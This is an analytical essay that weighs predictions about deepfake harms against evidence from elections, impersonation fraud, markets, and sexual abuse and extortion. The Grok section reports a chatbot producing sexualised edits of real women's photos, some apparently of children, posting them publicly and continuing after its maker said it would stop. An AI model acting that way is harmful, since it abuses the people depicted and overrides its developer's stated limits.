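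The second is that a fake can help the other side without converting anybody, just by making a candidate's supporters less keen to vote. In Hameleers's experiment, the damage was greatest among people who had liked the politician, because those who disliked Pelosi or Buma had already given them low ratings. The evidence from the Dutch crucifixion joke is more mixed, since the politician's rating fell from 4.54 to 4.12 among people who had not voted for his party, but hardly at all among its voters as a whole.

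Even a small loss of support could decide a close race. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Mind Matters (2019), wrote that a deepfake only has to damage a candidate "among enough voters to make a difference". Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their argument may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where the main parties are equally good at reaching voters and people already have all the misinformation they want. It is less convincing for primaries or local races, where voters may know little about the candidates and have no party loyalty to guide them.

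### From a survey answer to a vote

In a survey experiment, researchers make sure that people see the fake, ask for their opinion soon afterwards, and usually show them nothing from the other side. In a real campaign, most voters never see a given fake, and many who do also see a rebuttal. These differences tend to make a fake look more powerful in a survey than it would be in an election. Surveys also tend to understate a fake's power in other ways, because participants usually see it once, with no friend vouching for it, and some guess what the study is about (14% did in the Irish experiment). Researchers choose fakes meant to deceive, whereas most real political deepfakes are not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes*.

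Field experiments on ordinary campaigning suggest that the first set of differences matters more. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites an analysis of 40 such experiments, in which contact from campaigns and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. It also cites an eight-month online campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters, which had only a small effect on turnout. A fabricated scandal might have a larger effect than an ordinary ad, but the effect would have to be much larger to match the survey results.

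Research on AI-written persuasion shows a similar contrast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) was followed five months later by a field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

To measure how a deepfake affected an election result, a researcher would need two groups of voters who were alike except that only one had seen it. Social media platforms don't create such groups, because they show a clip to people who are likely to be interested in it and who already vote differently from everyone else. Choosing viewers at random would solve this, but no responsible researcher would release a damaging fake into a live campaign.

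The numbers are a further obstacle. A common rule of thumb for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of people who support the candidate and d is the change that the researcher wants to detect. If the candidate has half the vote, detecting a two-point change takes about 10,000 people in each group, and detecting a half-point change takes about 160,000. Barari and colleagues had 5,724 people in total.

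If a fake reaches one voter in five and makes 2% of those voters switch to the rival, it moves 0.4% of the vote and changes the margin by 0.8 points. That is enough to decide a very close election, but far too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

A faked robocall would be easier to study than a viral video, because phone records show who received it and public voter files show who voted. But comparing turnout between people who did and didn't get the call would be fair only if the caller had picked the numbers at random, and someone trying to sway an election has no reason to do that.

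## Fraud: impersonated executives, relatives and celebrities

A fraud is easier to confirm than a swung election, because the victim can usually say how much money is missing, while nobody could measure a fake's effect on an election. But it is harder to establish whether a deepfake was involved. Anyone could inspect the election fakes, whereas few fraud victims record the call, and a good mimic or a plain text message could often have deceived them too.

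### How an impersonation scam works

The scammer impersonates someone the target trusts or obeys, gives a reason to act at once so that the target doesn't check, and asks for a payment. Scammers who go after companies often approach finance staff because those employees can authorise payments.

A deepfake mainly helps a fraudster pass as someone else. Bateman (2020) points out in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* that skilled human impersonators can already copy voices, and that victims under pressure may blame a bad phone connection for anything odd they hear.

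An election forger has to fool thousands of people and keep them fooled until they vote. A scammer needs one believer, for as long as it takes to send a transfer. If the victim learns the truth an hour later, the money may already have moved on. The scammer can also keep trying. If each target independently has a probability p of paying, the chance that at least one of n targets pays is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

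If each target has a 1% chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling at least one is 63% after 100 targets and 95% after 300. A voice clone that most people would see through can therefore still be profitable.

Bateman distinguishes "broadcast" fakes, which spread in public, from "narrowcast" fakes, which go privately to a few people. Narrowcast fakes are also easier to deliver, because a phone call doesn't pass a content moderator, a fact-checker or a political opponent before it reaches the target. In 2020 he thought policymakers had paid little attention to narrowcast fakes.

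### What the forecasters expected

Chesney and Citron covered fraud in a few sentences of *Deep Fakes*. They wrote that people would steal identities for financial gain, and that audio or video of a supposed kidnapping victim might make it easier to extract a ransom. They also wrote that fakes might show people endorsing products, and imagined a fake of a rival company's chief executive, released in time to disrupt a merger or a bid for a government contract. They gave no dates or amounts, and mostly wrote "might" or "could".

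The UCL ranking that put fake audio and video first came out of a two-day workshop in February 2019. Of the 31 delegates, 14 were academics, 10 worked in government, defence or policing, and seven came from companies. In groups of four to six, they sorted possible crimes by four separate standards: the harm to victims, the profit to the criminal, how achievable the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. Their sorting grid had one place at each end and four in the middle, so they had to pick out the extreme cases. The organisers averaged the results, put the four scales on a common footing and scored each of 18 crimes as

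severity = min(achievability + difficulty of stopping it, harm + profit)

Taking the smaller sum keeps a crime from ranking high just because it would be terrible or just because it would be easy. A crime with sums of 3 and 0.5 scores 0.5.

Impersonation scored highly on all four standards. Its lowest score was for profit, because impersonation for money seemed likely to work better on individuals than on institutions. The delegates pictured scammers posing as people's children in video calls to elderly parents, and callers using a false voice to get into secure systems. The ranking did not estimate how likely these crimes were. The groups rated harm assuming the crime would succeed, and they were looking up to 15 years ahead.

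Bateman's study is the most useful of these documents to grade because he compared each of his ten scenarios with what criminals were already doing. He thought synthetic media was more likely to hurt particular people and businesses than whole markets. He expected technically skilled criminals with tailored schemes to be the most likely to adopt deepfakes, while many others would keep to simpler methods. Scams that clone a relative's voice took so much work that he expected them to remain less common than indiscriminate ones. He saw no serious threat to the stability of the global financial system or healthy national economies, but he worried more about emerging markets and countries already in a financial crisis.

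The experts he consulted disagreed sharply. At a private meeting in February 2020, some people in finance ranked deepfakes among their most serious technological problems, while others thought they were overhyped. Techdirt's *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* (2020), which Carnegie republished that August, said only that the next big financial crime "might involve deepfakes".

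The security company Trend Micro, the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI and the European Union's police agency Europol also published a joint study in 2020. *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence* separates documented misuse from future scenarios and includes a case study on deepfakes. Its clearest general forecast is that criminals would need less skill to use AI as companies offered it as a service.

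Only one prominent forecast put a figure on the losses. In *Predictions 2020*, the market research firm Forrester estimated that deepfake scams would cost more than $250 million in 2020. Nextgov's *2020 is the Year Data Gets Weaponized* reported the estimate in October 2019 and described it as a cost to business. Forrester's published summary supports the estimate with a single theft of $243,000. Reaching $250 million would have taken more than a thousand thefts of that size in one year.

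### False bosses

The crime behind Forrester's forecast took place in March 2019. The head of a British energy company took a call from a man who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, and sent €220,000 (about $243,000) to a supposed supplier in Hungary. He recognised his boss's slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice. When the caller asked for a second payment, the victim became suspicious, partly because the call came from an Austrian number.

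The evidence that a machine produced the voice is weak. The story came from the company's insurer, which did not name the company and thought that the criminals had used commercial software. Nobody has published a recording, so outside experts have been unable to test the claim. A skilled mimic who spoke German might also have fooled the victim, particularly since he expected to hear his boss.

Later writers gradually dropped these doubts. Forrester called the case "possibly the first of its kind", and Bateman wrote that the criminals had "apparently" used voice cloning. By 2023, *Warning*, a study of whether people can detect fake speech, presented the voice cloning as fact.

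*Warning* describes a second case, from 2020, in which a bank manager in Hong Kong took a call from someone who sounded like a company director he had spoken to before. The caller wanted transfers of $35 million, and the manager sent $400,000 before he realised that something was wrong. Other accounts of the case, which is one of the best known, put the loss at the full $35 million, almost 90 times as much. They describe the $400,000 as the part that investigators traced to American bank accounts.

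The evidence for the largest known case is much better. In early 2024 a finance worker sent fraudsters US$25 million after a video meeting with a fake chief financial officer, according to Fintech News Switzerland. He worked in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, which later confirmed that it was the victim. An earlier message about a secret transaction had made him suspicious, but several people he recognised seemed to be at the meeting, and he made 15 transfers afterwards.

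According to Hong Kong's authorities, the fraudsters who took $25 million from Arup made their videos in advance from public footage, and the supposed colleagues hardly interacted with the worker. The fakes only had to look right during a short meeting in which the senior people did the talking. The case is therefore not proof, as people often claim, that criminals can now impersonate someone live on video. Bateman had suggested in 2020 that a criminal could swap faces during a live video call, but the Arup fraudsters did not do this.

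### Relatives, celebrities and job candidates

Scammers were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before anyone could clone a voice. In the cloned version, the target hears a familiar voice crying or pleading, and then a demand for bail, hospital fees or ransom. Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona told a US Senate committee in June 2023 that she had answered a call and heard what she took to be her daughter sobbing, before a man demanded money. Her daughter was safe, and DeStefano did not pay. The call closely matched Chesney and Citron's kidnapping scenario, but the main evidence that AI produced the voice is DeStefano's certainty that it was her daughter's.

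In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were sending families altered "proof-of-life" pictures in kidnappings that never happened. This scam is even closer to the scenario, which included video as well as sound.

Even so, reported losses are small. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), puts losses from family-emergency scams at just over $5 million in its chapter on AI. The report doesn't make clear whether all of those calls used a cloned voice. Many victims are probably too embarrassed to complain, and each payment may be small, but the losses would have to be enormously under-reported to rival those from investment fraud.

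On these figures, Bateman was therefore right to expect that tailored family scams would stay relatively rare, but his reasoning is more dated. He wrote that deepfakes would be neither feasible nor profitable for scammers who call thousands of elderly people at random. At the time, one seller needed about five minutes of speech to make a convincing clone. Cloning is now quick and cheap, and the laborious part is working out who is related to whom and finding a recording of the right relative.

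He also doubted that calls in the voice of a senior politician would work, because many people would find it strange to hear from one. In 2025 the FBI issued two warnings about criminals who impersonated senior US officials, partly with AI-generated voice messages. Many of the targets were current or former officials themselves, who would not find such a message strange.

Forecasters gave even less attention to celebrity investment ads than to family calls, yet these ads belong to the category with by far the largest official losses. A typical ad shows a fake businessman or television presenter recommending a trading scheme. People who respond join a chat group or speak to an "adviser", who persuades them to pay in more and more. The FBI describes AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures on social media and in video calls.

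Such an ad doesn't have to deceive anyone in real time, so the scammers can take as long as they like to improve the clip, show it to millions of people, and wait for the few who believe it to get in touch. The ad is only part of the scam, and the conversations that follow can last for months. Chesney and Citron anticipated the ads in a single remark about false endorsements. Bateman also mentioned fake celebrity endorsements, but as a way to push up a company's share price.

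Fake job candidates were missing from all these forecasts. These applicants use a false face or voice in interviews for remote jobs. Their aim is often to get into the employer's computer network, which is how the FBI explains the low losses it sees. The UCL delegates and Jay Stokes of Microsoft had both expected criminals to use fake voices to get into secure systems, but they pictured a phone call from a supposed insider rather than a job application.

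The FBI puts AI-related losses from employment scams at almost $13 million. The bureau defines employment fraud as a crime against someone who believes they have a legitimate job and then loses or launders money. Most victims who fit this definition are workers deceived by false employers, so the figure is weak evidence about fake candidates.

### What the official figures can show

In 2025 IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints, with losses of $20.9 billion. It tagged 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) as AI-related, and those complainants lost $893 million (4.3% of all losses). People aged 60 or over lost $352 million of the AI-related total.

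| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Tech support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and family emergency | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
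| All types | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise is the FBI's name for tricking a company into sending a payment, often through a hacked or imitated email account, and it includes phone calls from people posing as bosses. A single theft as large as Arup's would have nearly doubled the AI-related losses of this type that Americans reported in 2025. The table is also inexact, since the FBI's full breakdown by type of crime adds up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, well short of its AI totals.

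The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI at all, which can inflate the number of deepfakes. A victim who lost money on a worthless "AI trading system" would count, even if every person and picture in the scheme was real. The UCL workshop treated the sale of bogus AI as a separate crime, which it called "snake oil". Complaints about scripts and messages written by chatbots also count, and some victims may guess that a voice was synthetic because they have heard of voice cloning.

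The same definition misses every victim who never suspected AI, and victims of a good deepfake have no reason to mention AI. The FBI believes that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. Its evidence is that investment scams cost more than $8 billion in all, while complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million. But the gap would look the same if most investment scammers still worked without AI, so it doesn't show that AI was involved in the rest.

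These figures also cannot measure how fast AI fraud has grown, because the FBI did not record the AI tag in 2023 or 2024.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which collects consumers' reports of fraud, has a longer series, but its headline totals don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't. The FTC (2026) received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025, with losses of $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% in a year. Bateman reports losses of $667 million for 2019, so reported losses grew more than fivefold in six years. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *FTC Reports $3.5 Billion Lost to Imposter Scams in 2025* (2026) puts reported losses from all types of fraud at about $16 billion, a record.

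Deepfakes may not explain most of this growth. Government Executive (2026) reports that complaints to the FBI about false government officials rose from about 17,300 to nearly 32,500 in a year, and describes a wider surge in impersonation driven by AI voice and messaging tools. But the FBI tagged fewer than 1% of those complaints as AI-related. The FTC attributes a 40% rise in its reports of government impostors partly to a wave of messages about unpaid road tolls, which don't require a fake face or voice. Some of the most costly scams in the FTC's data begin with a fake security alert, often in the name of the target's bank, which doesn't require a deepfake either.

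The two agencies also disagree about how quickly this kind of fraud is growing. Losses to people posing as officials almost doubled in the FBI's count, from about $405 million to $798 million, but rose only from $866 million to about $920 million in the FTC's. The agencies agree more closely on investment scams. The FBI's figure is $8.6 billion, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, gives the FTC's as $7.9 billion. People can report the same loss to both agencies, so adding the totals together could count some losses twice.

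People now report losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year to scams they connect with AI, but we can't tell from these figures how much of that money depended on a fake face or voice. Even when a deepfake is proven, the victim might also have paid in response to an ordinary email.

### The market crash that did not come

Bateman studied the danger to financial markets more closely than Senator Sasse or Stokes had. He used as his benchmark an April 2013 attack in which hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 index of large American companies lost $136 billion in value in three minutes and recovered in the next three.

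The closest AI equivalent since then came in May 2023, when a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter through accounts that looked trustworthy. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The picture wasn't strictly a deepfake, and its effect depended as much on the accounts that shared it as on its quality.

Plain text has moved markets far more than deepfakes have. In April 2025 a false report that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in his new tariffs briefly added more than $2 trillion to the value of American shares, before the White House denied it. Traders and their software react to a headline within seconds, so a forger gains little by adding a video. Thousands of people in large markets also have a strong financial reason to check quickly whether a claim is true.

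Bateman thought small companies were easier targets because their share prices move more readily and they have fewer means to defend themselves. Something like this did happen, though less publicly. In July 2025 the FBI warned about fraudulent investment clubs on social media and messaging apps. The organisers hold shares in a small company, persuade members to buy, and sell once the price has risen. Some clubs use AI-generated celebrities or executives to win people's trust. The FBI counted about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs in 2025, with losses of $160 million, but doesn't say how many involved AI.

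Bateman expected people who faked media to move a share price to broadcast it to the whole market. The clubs instead recruit their buyers privately, which is closer to the method he called narrowcast. Chesney and Citron described a fake that wrecks a merger. No such case is well known, and a company that lost a deal this way would have had good reason to publicise it.

No deepfake threatened the stability of a major economy. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Messages on social media and in private groups helped spread the panic, but the bank's losses were real. Bateman had written that rumours of weakness at a bank usually follow genuine problems.

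### Grades

| Forecast | Form it took | Size and timing | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: attackers will use speech synthesis to pose as trusted people | Voice calls, as predicted | No size given; on time if the 2019 or 2020 voice was a clone | Probably borne out |
| *Deep Fakes*: false kidnapping claims with audio or video | Voice calls and altered pictures | No size or date given; reported by 2023 | Cannot be graded strictly, but it happened |
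| *Deep Fakes*: false endorsements | Recorded ads | No size or date given; common by 2025 | Cannot be graded strictly, but it happened |
| UCL workshop, 2019: impersonation is the most worrying AI crime | Mostly ads and calls, rather than video calls from false children | Looks ahead to 2034 | Cannot be graded yet |
| Forrester, 2019: costs above $250 million in 2020 | Voice in the known cases | Far too early | Not borne out in 2020; possibly borne out late |
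| Bateman, 2020: criminals could use live face swaps in payment fraud | Recorded video in the Arup case | $25 million in 2024 | Borne out in another form |
| Bateman, 2020: tailored family scams stay less common than indiscriminate ones | Voice calls | About $5 million in 2025 | Borne out on official figures |
| Bateman, 2020: no serious threat to healthy economies | One brief dip, from a still picture | None by December 2026 | Borne out |
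| Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol, 2020: AI services reduce the skill criminals need | Cheap voice cloning and video tools | No date given; clear by 2024 | Borne out |

Forrester's forecast is the hardest of these to judge because no official count of deepfake losses exists for 2020, and "costs associated with" scams could include what companies spend on training and security as well as what thieves take. But a thousand thefts like the one in Britain would have left more evidence than the handful of cases Bateman could find that July.

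Forrester's forecast for 2020 may have come true by 2025, depending on how much of the FBI's $893 million in losses involved fake voices or faces. If the share was 28%, Americans alone lost more than $250 million to deepfake scams that year, which is plausible given how much of the total comes from investment fraud. However, if the forecast covers only thefts from companies, as Nextgov's description implies, the nearest official figure is the $30 million lost to AI-related business email compromise, about an eighth of what Forrester predicted.

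Measured by money lost, Bateman was also right to doubt that extortionists would switch to deepfakes in large numbers. Americans reported losing $122 million to extortion in 2025, and the FBI linked only $2.9 million of that to AI. But money is a poor measure of the harm when the threat is to publish a sexual image.

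## Sexual abuse and harassment

Sexual abuse was the only one of the four harms already happening when people wrote the warnings, so forecasters didn't have to guess whether anyone would use deepfakes for it. They could still be wrong about who the victims and offenders would be, whether the fakes would be videos or pictures, and how many people they would hurt.

### What people expected

Samantha Cole's December 2017 report was about famous women, though according to its headline "we're all" in trouble. By late January 2018 she was reporting that people had begun making fake pornography of their friends and classmates.

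Chesney and Citron used similar examples in *Deep Fakes*. One man on Reddit wanted to put his ex-girlfriend into a pornographic video. Another, on the chat service Discord, had made a "pretty good" one of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photos from her social media accounts. Chesney and Citron wrote that "in all likelihood" most victims of such videos would be female, as most victims of cyberstalking and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) already were. They thought blackmailers might use fakes to demand money, business secrets or real nude pictures. They also expected people to use fakes to sabotage rivals at work, in love, in sport or in politics. They gave no numbers or dates for these predictions.

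The first large count came a year later in *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report for Deeptrace, a security company in Amsterdam. It found 14,678 deepfake videos on the open web, up from 7,964 in December 2018. About 96% were pornographic, and none of the pornographic videos analysed showed a man.

Ajder and colleagues also reported that 99% of the women in these videos were entertainers, but this is weak evidence that private people were not at risk, because the study's method could hardly have found them. The researchers took names from the video titles and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database in which most private individuals have no entry. They also largely skipped the dark web and sites outside the English-speaking internet, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*. The count would not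 include fakes shared privately, such as one a man makes of his ex-girlfriend and sends to her friends.

The same document's case study of DeepNude was a better guide to the future. This app, released in June 2019, turned photos of clothed women into fake nudes. It needed one photo and 30 seconds, and the full version cost $50. It didn't work on men, because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women. After Cole published a critical article, so many people visited the website that it crashed. The makers withdrew the app, but other people kept distributing copies. Ajder and colleagues predicted that the software would "continue to spread and mutate like a virus". Such tools are now called nudify apps. DeepNude made still pictures, so the 14,678 videos include none of its output.

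### How much attention the warnings gave it

Chesney and Citron devoted about four paragraphs to fake sex videos, roughly as many as to election manipulation. Most of the other well-known documents left out sexual abuse because they were about foreign influence, election disinformation or finance.

Deeptrace's researchers wrote three pages on pornography and six on politics and cybersecurity, even though they had found that 96% of deepfake videos were pornographic. Joseph Cox, a journalist at Vice, drew the more obvious conclusion from their count, writing that political actors might adopt deepfakes in future but that people were still using them for their original purpose, to target and harass women. Researchers who build detectors largely ignored this use. Only one of the 389 detection papers that Raza sorted by threat was mainly about non-consensual intimate imagery made by the victim's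 peers.

### Why it spread

The most obvious reason is that offenders now need far fewer photos. The Discord user had collected 380 in 2018, and one service that Deeptrace examined in 2019 required 250 photos and two days of processing. DeepNude and its successors need only one, which almost anyone can copy from a social media profile. Some nudify apps can now turn that photo into a sexual video, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* by the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it.

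Graphika, a company that studies social networks, counted 24 million visitors to 34 providers of these tools in September 2023. In 2025 the publication Indicator found that 85 nudify sites had a combined average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The two counts covered different sets of sites, so the lower figure is not evidence that demand fell.

The offender also often knows the victim. In October 2020 Deeptrace, by then renamed Sensity, described a bot on the messaging service Telegram that had produced fake nudes of more than 100,000 women. In a poll of the bot's users, 63% said they were most interested in women they knew in real life. An acquaintance can easily get the victim's photos and knows whose opinion matters to her. An offender can humiliate a classmate by posting a fake in one group chat, a far smaller audience than the thousands of undecided voters someone would have to find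 to swing an election.

A sexual deepfake can humiliate the victim even if nobody believes it is real, so experts who judged the danger by realism underestimated it. In 2019 Siwei Lyu, who studies digital forgeries, told IEEE Spectrum that most deepfakes were still face swaps, which "limits the damage to a certain extent". He thought the danger would come once software could take over a person's whole body.

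Private distribution also protects offenders. Journalists and opponents quickly exposed most of the election fakes because they could see them, but pictures in a closed chat don't get that scrutiny. Even if a platform removes one copy, it can't delete the others from people's phones.

### How many people it has happened to

Surveys give a better idea of scale than police records, because most victims never go to the police. In 2023 Rebecca Umbach, Nicola Henry and colleagues asked more than 16,000 adults in ten countries about sexual deepfakes. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims, and 1.8% said they had victimized someone else.

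The figures for young people seem to be higher. Thorn, an American charity that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States and reported in 2025 that 6% had been victims of deepfake nudes. In the same survey, 2% said they had made one, which would mean about ten students in a school of 500.

The broadest survey of children is by UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, with Interpol and ECPAT, a network against child exploitation. They interviewed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each of 11 countries. From these roughly 11,000 interviews and population figures, the researchers estimated that somebody had made sexual deepfakes of at least 1.2 million children in the past year. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reported this estimate as the number of children who had "disclosed" the abuse.

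The highest national rates were about one child in 25, or 4%. With 1,000 children per country, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012

so the true rate in such a country is probably between 2.8% and 5.2%. This assumes a simple random sample, and household surveys are usually a little less precise. Some children will also have been victims without knowing it, and others may have counted a crude joke made in an ordinary photo editor. Those errors pull in opposite directions, and would have to be very large to bring the total down to the thousands that police forces record.

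### South Korea's schools

On 25 August 2024, someone posted on X a list of hundreds of South Korean schools and universities where students had supposedly been victims of sexual deepfakes. The education ministry had recorded 196 victims so far that year, 186 students and 10 teachers, according to The Korea Times (2024). News media had found a Telegram chatroom with nearly 227,000 users where bots turned photos into fake nudes. The lists were unconfirmed, but many girls and women took their pictures off social media, ABC News reported, and the police began a seven-month crackdown.

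The ministry's count of student victims later reached 814. Of the 516 cases that schools had reported, 284 were in high schools, 215 in middle schools and 17 in elementary schools, according to The Asia Business Daily. Raza writes of thousands of victims. That may well be true, since many pupils would not have told a teacher, but these official figures don't establish it.

Police in South Korea arrested 573 people for deepfake sex crimes between January and November 2024, and 463 of them (81%) were teenagers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *4 out of 5 Suspects in 'Deepfake Sexual Crime' Are Teenagers*. Ninety-four were under 14, too young for criminal punishment there. Most victims from 2021 to 2023 were also teenagers (315 of 527, or 60%), according to The Star's *Police* (2024).

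South Korea's national support centre for victims received 423 reports of manipulated images in 2023 and 1,384 in 2024 (South China Morning Post, 2025). Recorded deepfake crimes in the country, by offenders of all ages, rose from 52 in 2022 to 548 in 2024 (Yoon, 2025, *Deepfake, other digital sex crimes by South Korean teens nearly double*). Some of this increase reflects more reporting. When the police announced their crackdown, reports rose from 1.85 a day to 6.98. The abuse itself is very unlikely to have almost quadrupled at the same moment, so victims must have become more willing to come forward, or more aware that someone had made fakes of them.

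Many suspects treated the fakes as entertainment to share with friends and didn't realise they were committing a serious crime, according to Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime team in the Seoul police (Korea Times, *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*, 2026). Schools may have encouraged this attitude. A lawyer in Daum's *Gov't claims aside, students receive slaps on wrist for deepfake porn* said schools usually punished deepfake cases lightly because reviewers saw them as violence without physical contact.

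Similar abuse has occurred outside South Korea. In 2023, boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to make fake nude images from photos of more than 20 local girls, and a court later gave 15 children a year's probation.

### Images of child abuse

Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) analysts identified 13 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, more than 260 times as many. Raza cites these figures to show how fast the harm is growing.

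The two numbers match the Internet Watch Foundation's report, but they misrepresent the overall trend. The same report gives a combined total of 15,036 AI-made images and videos for the two years, including 8,029 in 2025. That leaves about 7,000 for 2024, so the total rose by only about a seventh. Still images must have fallen, from almost 7,000 to about 4,500.

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) think that offenders may have switched from pictures to videos after developers released several open-source video generators in 2025. The charity warns that its totals depend on where its analysts look and on what the public reports. A starting figure as low as 13 also makes any increase look large as a multiple. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that AI-made videos were about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos the charity assessed in 2025. But 65% of the AI-made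 videos fell into the most serious legal category, compared with 43% of other videos.

The number of still images has since risen again. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 in those six months, 40% more than in all of 2025. At that rate, the year's total would be nearly twice that of 2024, which is rapid growth but far less than 260-fold. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and sex.

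Some of this material shows no identifiable child and so is not a deepfake. The best British evidence on children who recognise themselves comes from Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. Since 2025 it has let them indicate that they think an image is fake. It received 397 such reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Some of the reported images were edited without AI, and part of the increase may come from children learning about the service.

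### Grok

Most of this abuse happens out of sight, but for about two weeks around New Year 2026, some of it happened publicly on X. Users discovered that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would edit a photo of a real woman to show her in a bikini or less clothing if they asked in a reply to her post. Grok then posted the result in the same thread, where she and her followers could see it.

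The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million pictures that Grok posted in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted underwear and swimwear as sexualised, and a picture alone can't show whether the person in it had agreed to it. Even if only a tenth of the 3 million were abusive, that would be about 20 times the number of deepfake videos that Deeptrace found on the open web in 2019.

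Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations. xAI first restricted the feature to paying users, then said that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothes. Reuters journalists tested Grok in the second half of January and found that it often still did so.

Chesney and Citron had expected easy-to-use tools to spread through commercial products and black markets. Neither they nor Deeptrace described a tool built into a major social network, which could make a fake and deliver it to the victim's followers in one step.

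### Sabotage and extortion

The sabotage that Chesney and Citron described had begun before they posted their article. In April 2018 the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub criticised public support for men accused of raping and murdering an eight-year-old girl. Within days, people circulated a pornographic deepfake of her on WhatsApp and social media, and others published her phone number. She became ill enough to go to hospital, and wrote later that year that she was much more cautious about what she said online.

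Women in politics have had similar experiences. In December 2024 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, reported finding sexual deepfakes of 26 members of the US Congress. Of these, 25 were women, or about one in six congresswomen. In Northern Ireland in 2022, a few weeks before an election, strangers spread a sexual video that they falsely said showed Cara Hunter, a candidate for the regional assembly. It isn't certain how the video was made. She kept her seat by 14 votes, so a slightly larger effect could have cost her the election. Most of the famous election warnings were about deepfakes of a candidate saying something appalling, not about sexual material.

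Non-sexual sabotage seems to be rarer, though one case closely resembles a forecast by Chesney and Citron, who had imagined a fake of somebody shouting racist abuse. In January 2024 a recording spread in which the principal of a high school near Baltimore seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and went on leave. Police concluded that the school's athletic director had cloned the principal's voice because the principal was investigating him.

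Extortion with fakes has also happened. The FBI warned in June 2023 that criminals were turning ordinary photos into sexual images and threatening to publish them. But knowing that deepfakes exist can make people vulnerable even when there is no fake. *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes* (Moon, 2025) describes four South Korean teenagers who pressured victims into making real videos by falsely telling them that fake videos of them were already circulating.

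The prediction that most victims would be female fits extortion less well. In Britain, reports of sexual extortion to Report Remove had passed the 2025 total by October 2026, and 95% involved boys, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. Many such schemes start by persuading a boy to send a real picture, and the share that use fakes is unknown, so this figure doesn't measure deepfake extortion.

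### Whether the laws have worked

When Chesney and Citron wrote, few laws mentioned sexual deepfakes. In May 2025, the US Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone, including AI-made ones, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. It is too early to tell whether the law has reduced the abuse, because the Federal Trade Commission has only been able to enforce the removal requirement since 19 May 2026. In 2024, Britain made it a crime to share a sexual deepfake of an adult, and in 2026 it made creating one a crime. It has also banned adapting or distributing AI models designed to produce child abuse images.

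South Korea offers the best evidence so far. Until October 2024, prosecutors there had to prove that a person had made a fake intending to distribute it. The police arrest rate for fake sexual material was 48% in 2023, and about half of those who went to trial received suspended sentences, according to NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024). The new law removed the requirement to prove intent and made it a crime to possess or watch such material. In the year from November 2024, police took enforcement action in 1,462 of 1,827 deepfake offences (80%), according to Moon. The 80% figure covers a wider range of offences, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 48%, but the improvement is large.

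This suggests that the law helped the police catch people. The counts can't show whether fewer people offended, because a crackdown also produces more reports. Enforcement is still weak on foreign platforms, which answered only 58% of the 26,697 data requests from Korean police. A Korean regulator told the forum covered by The Korea Times that overseas sites rarely comply with requests to remove content.

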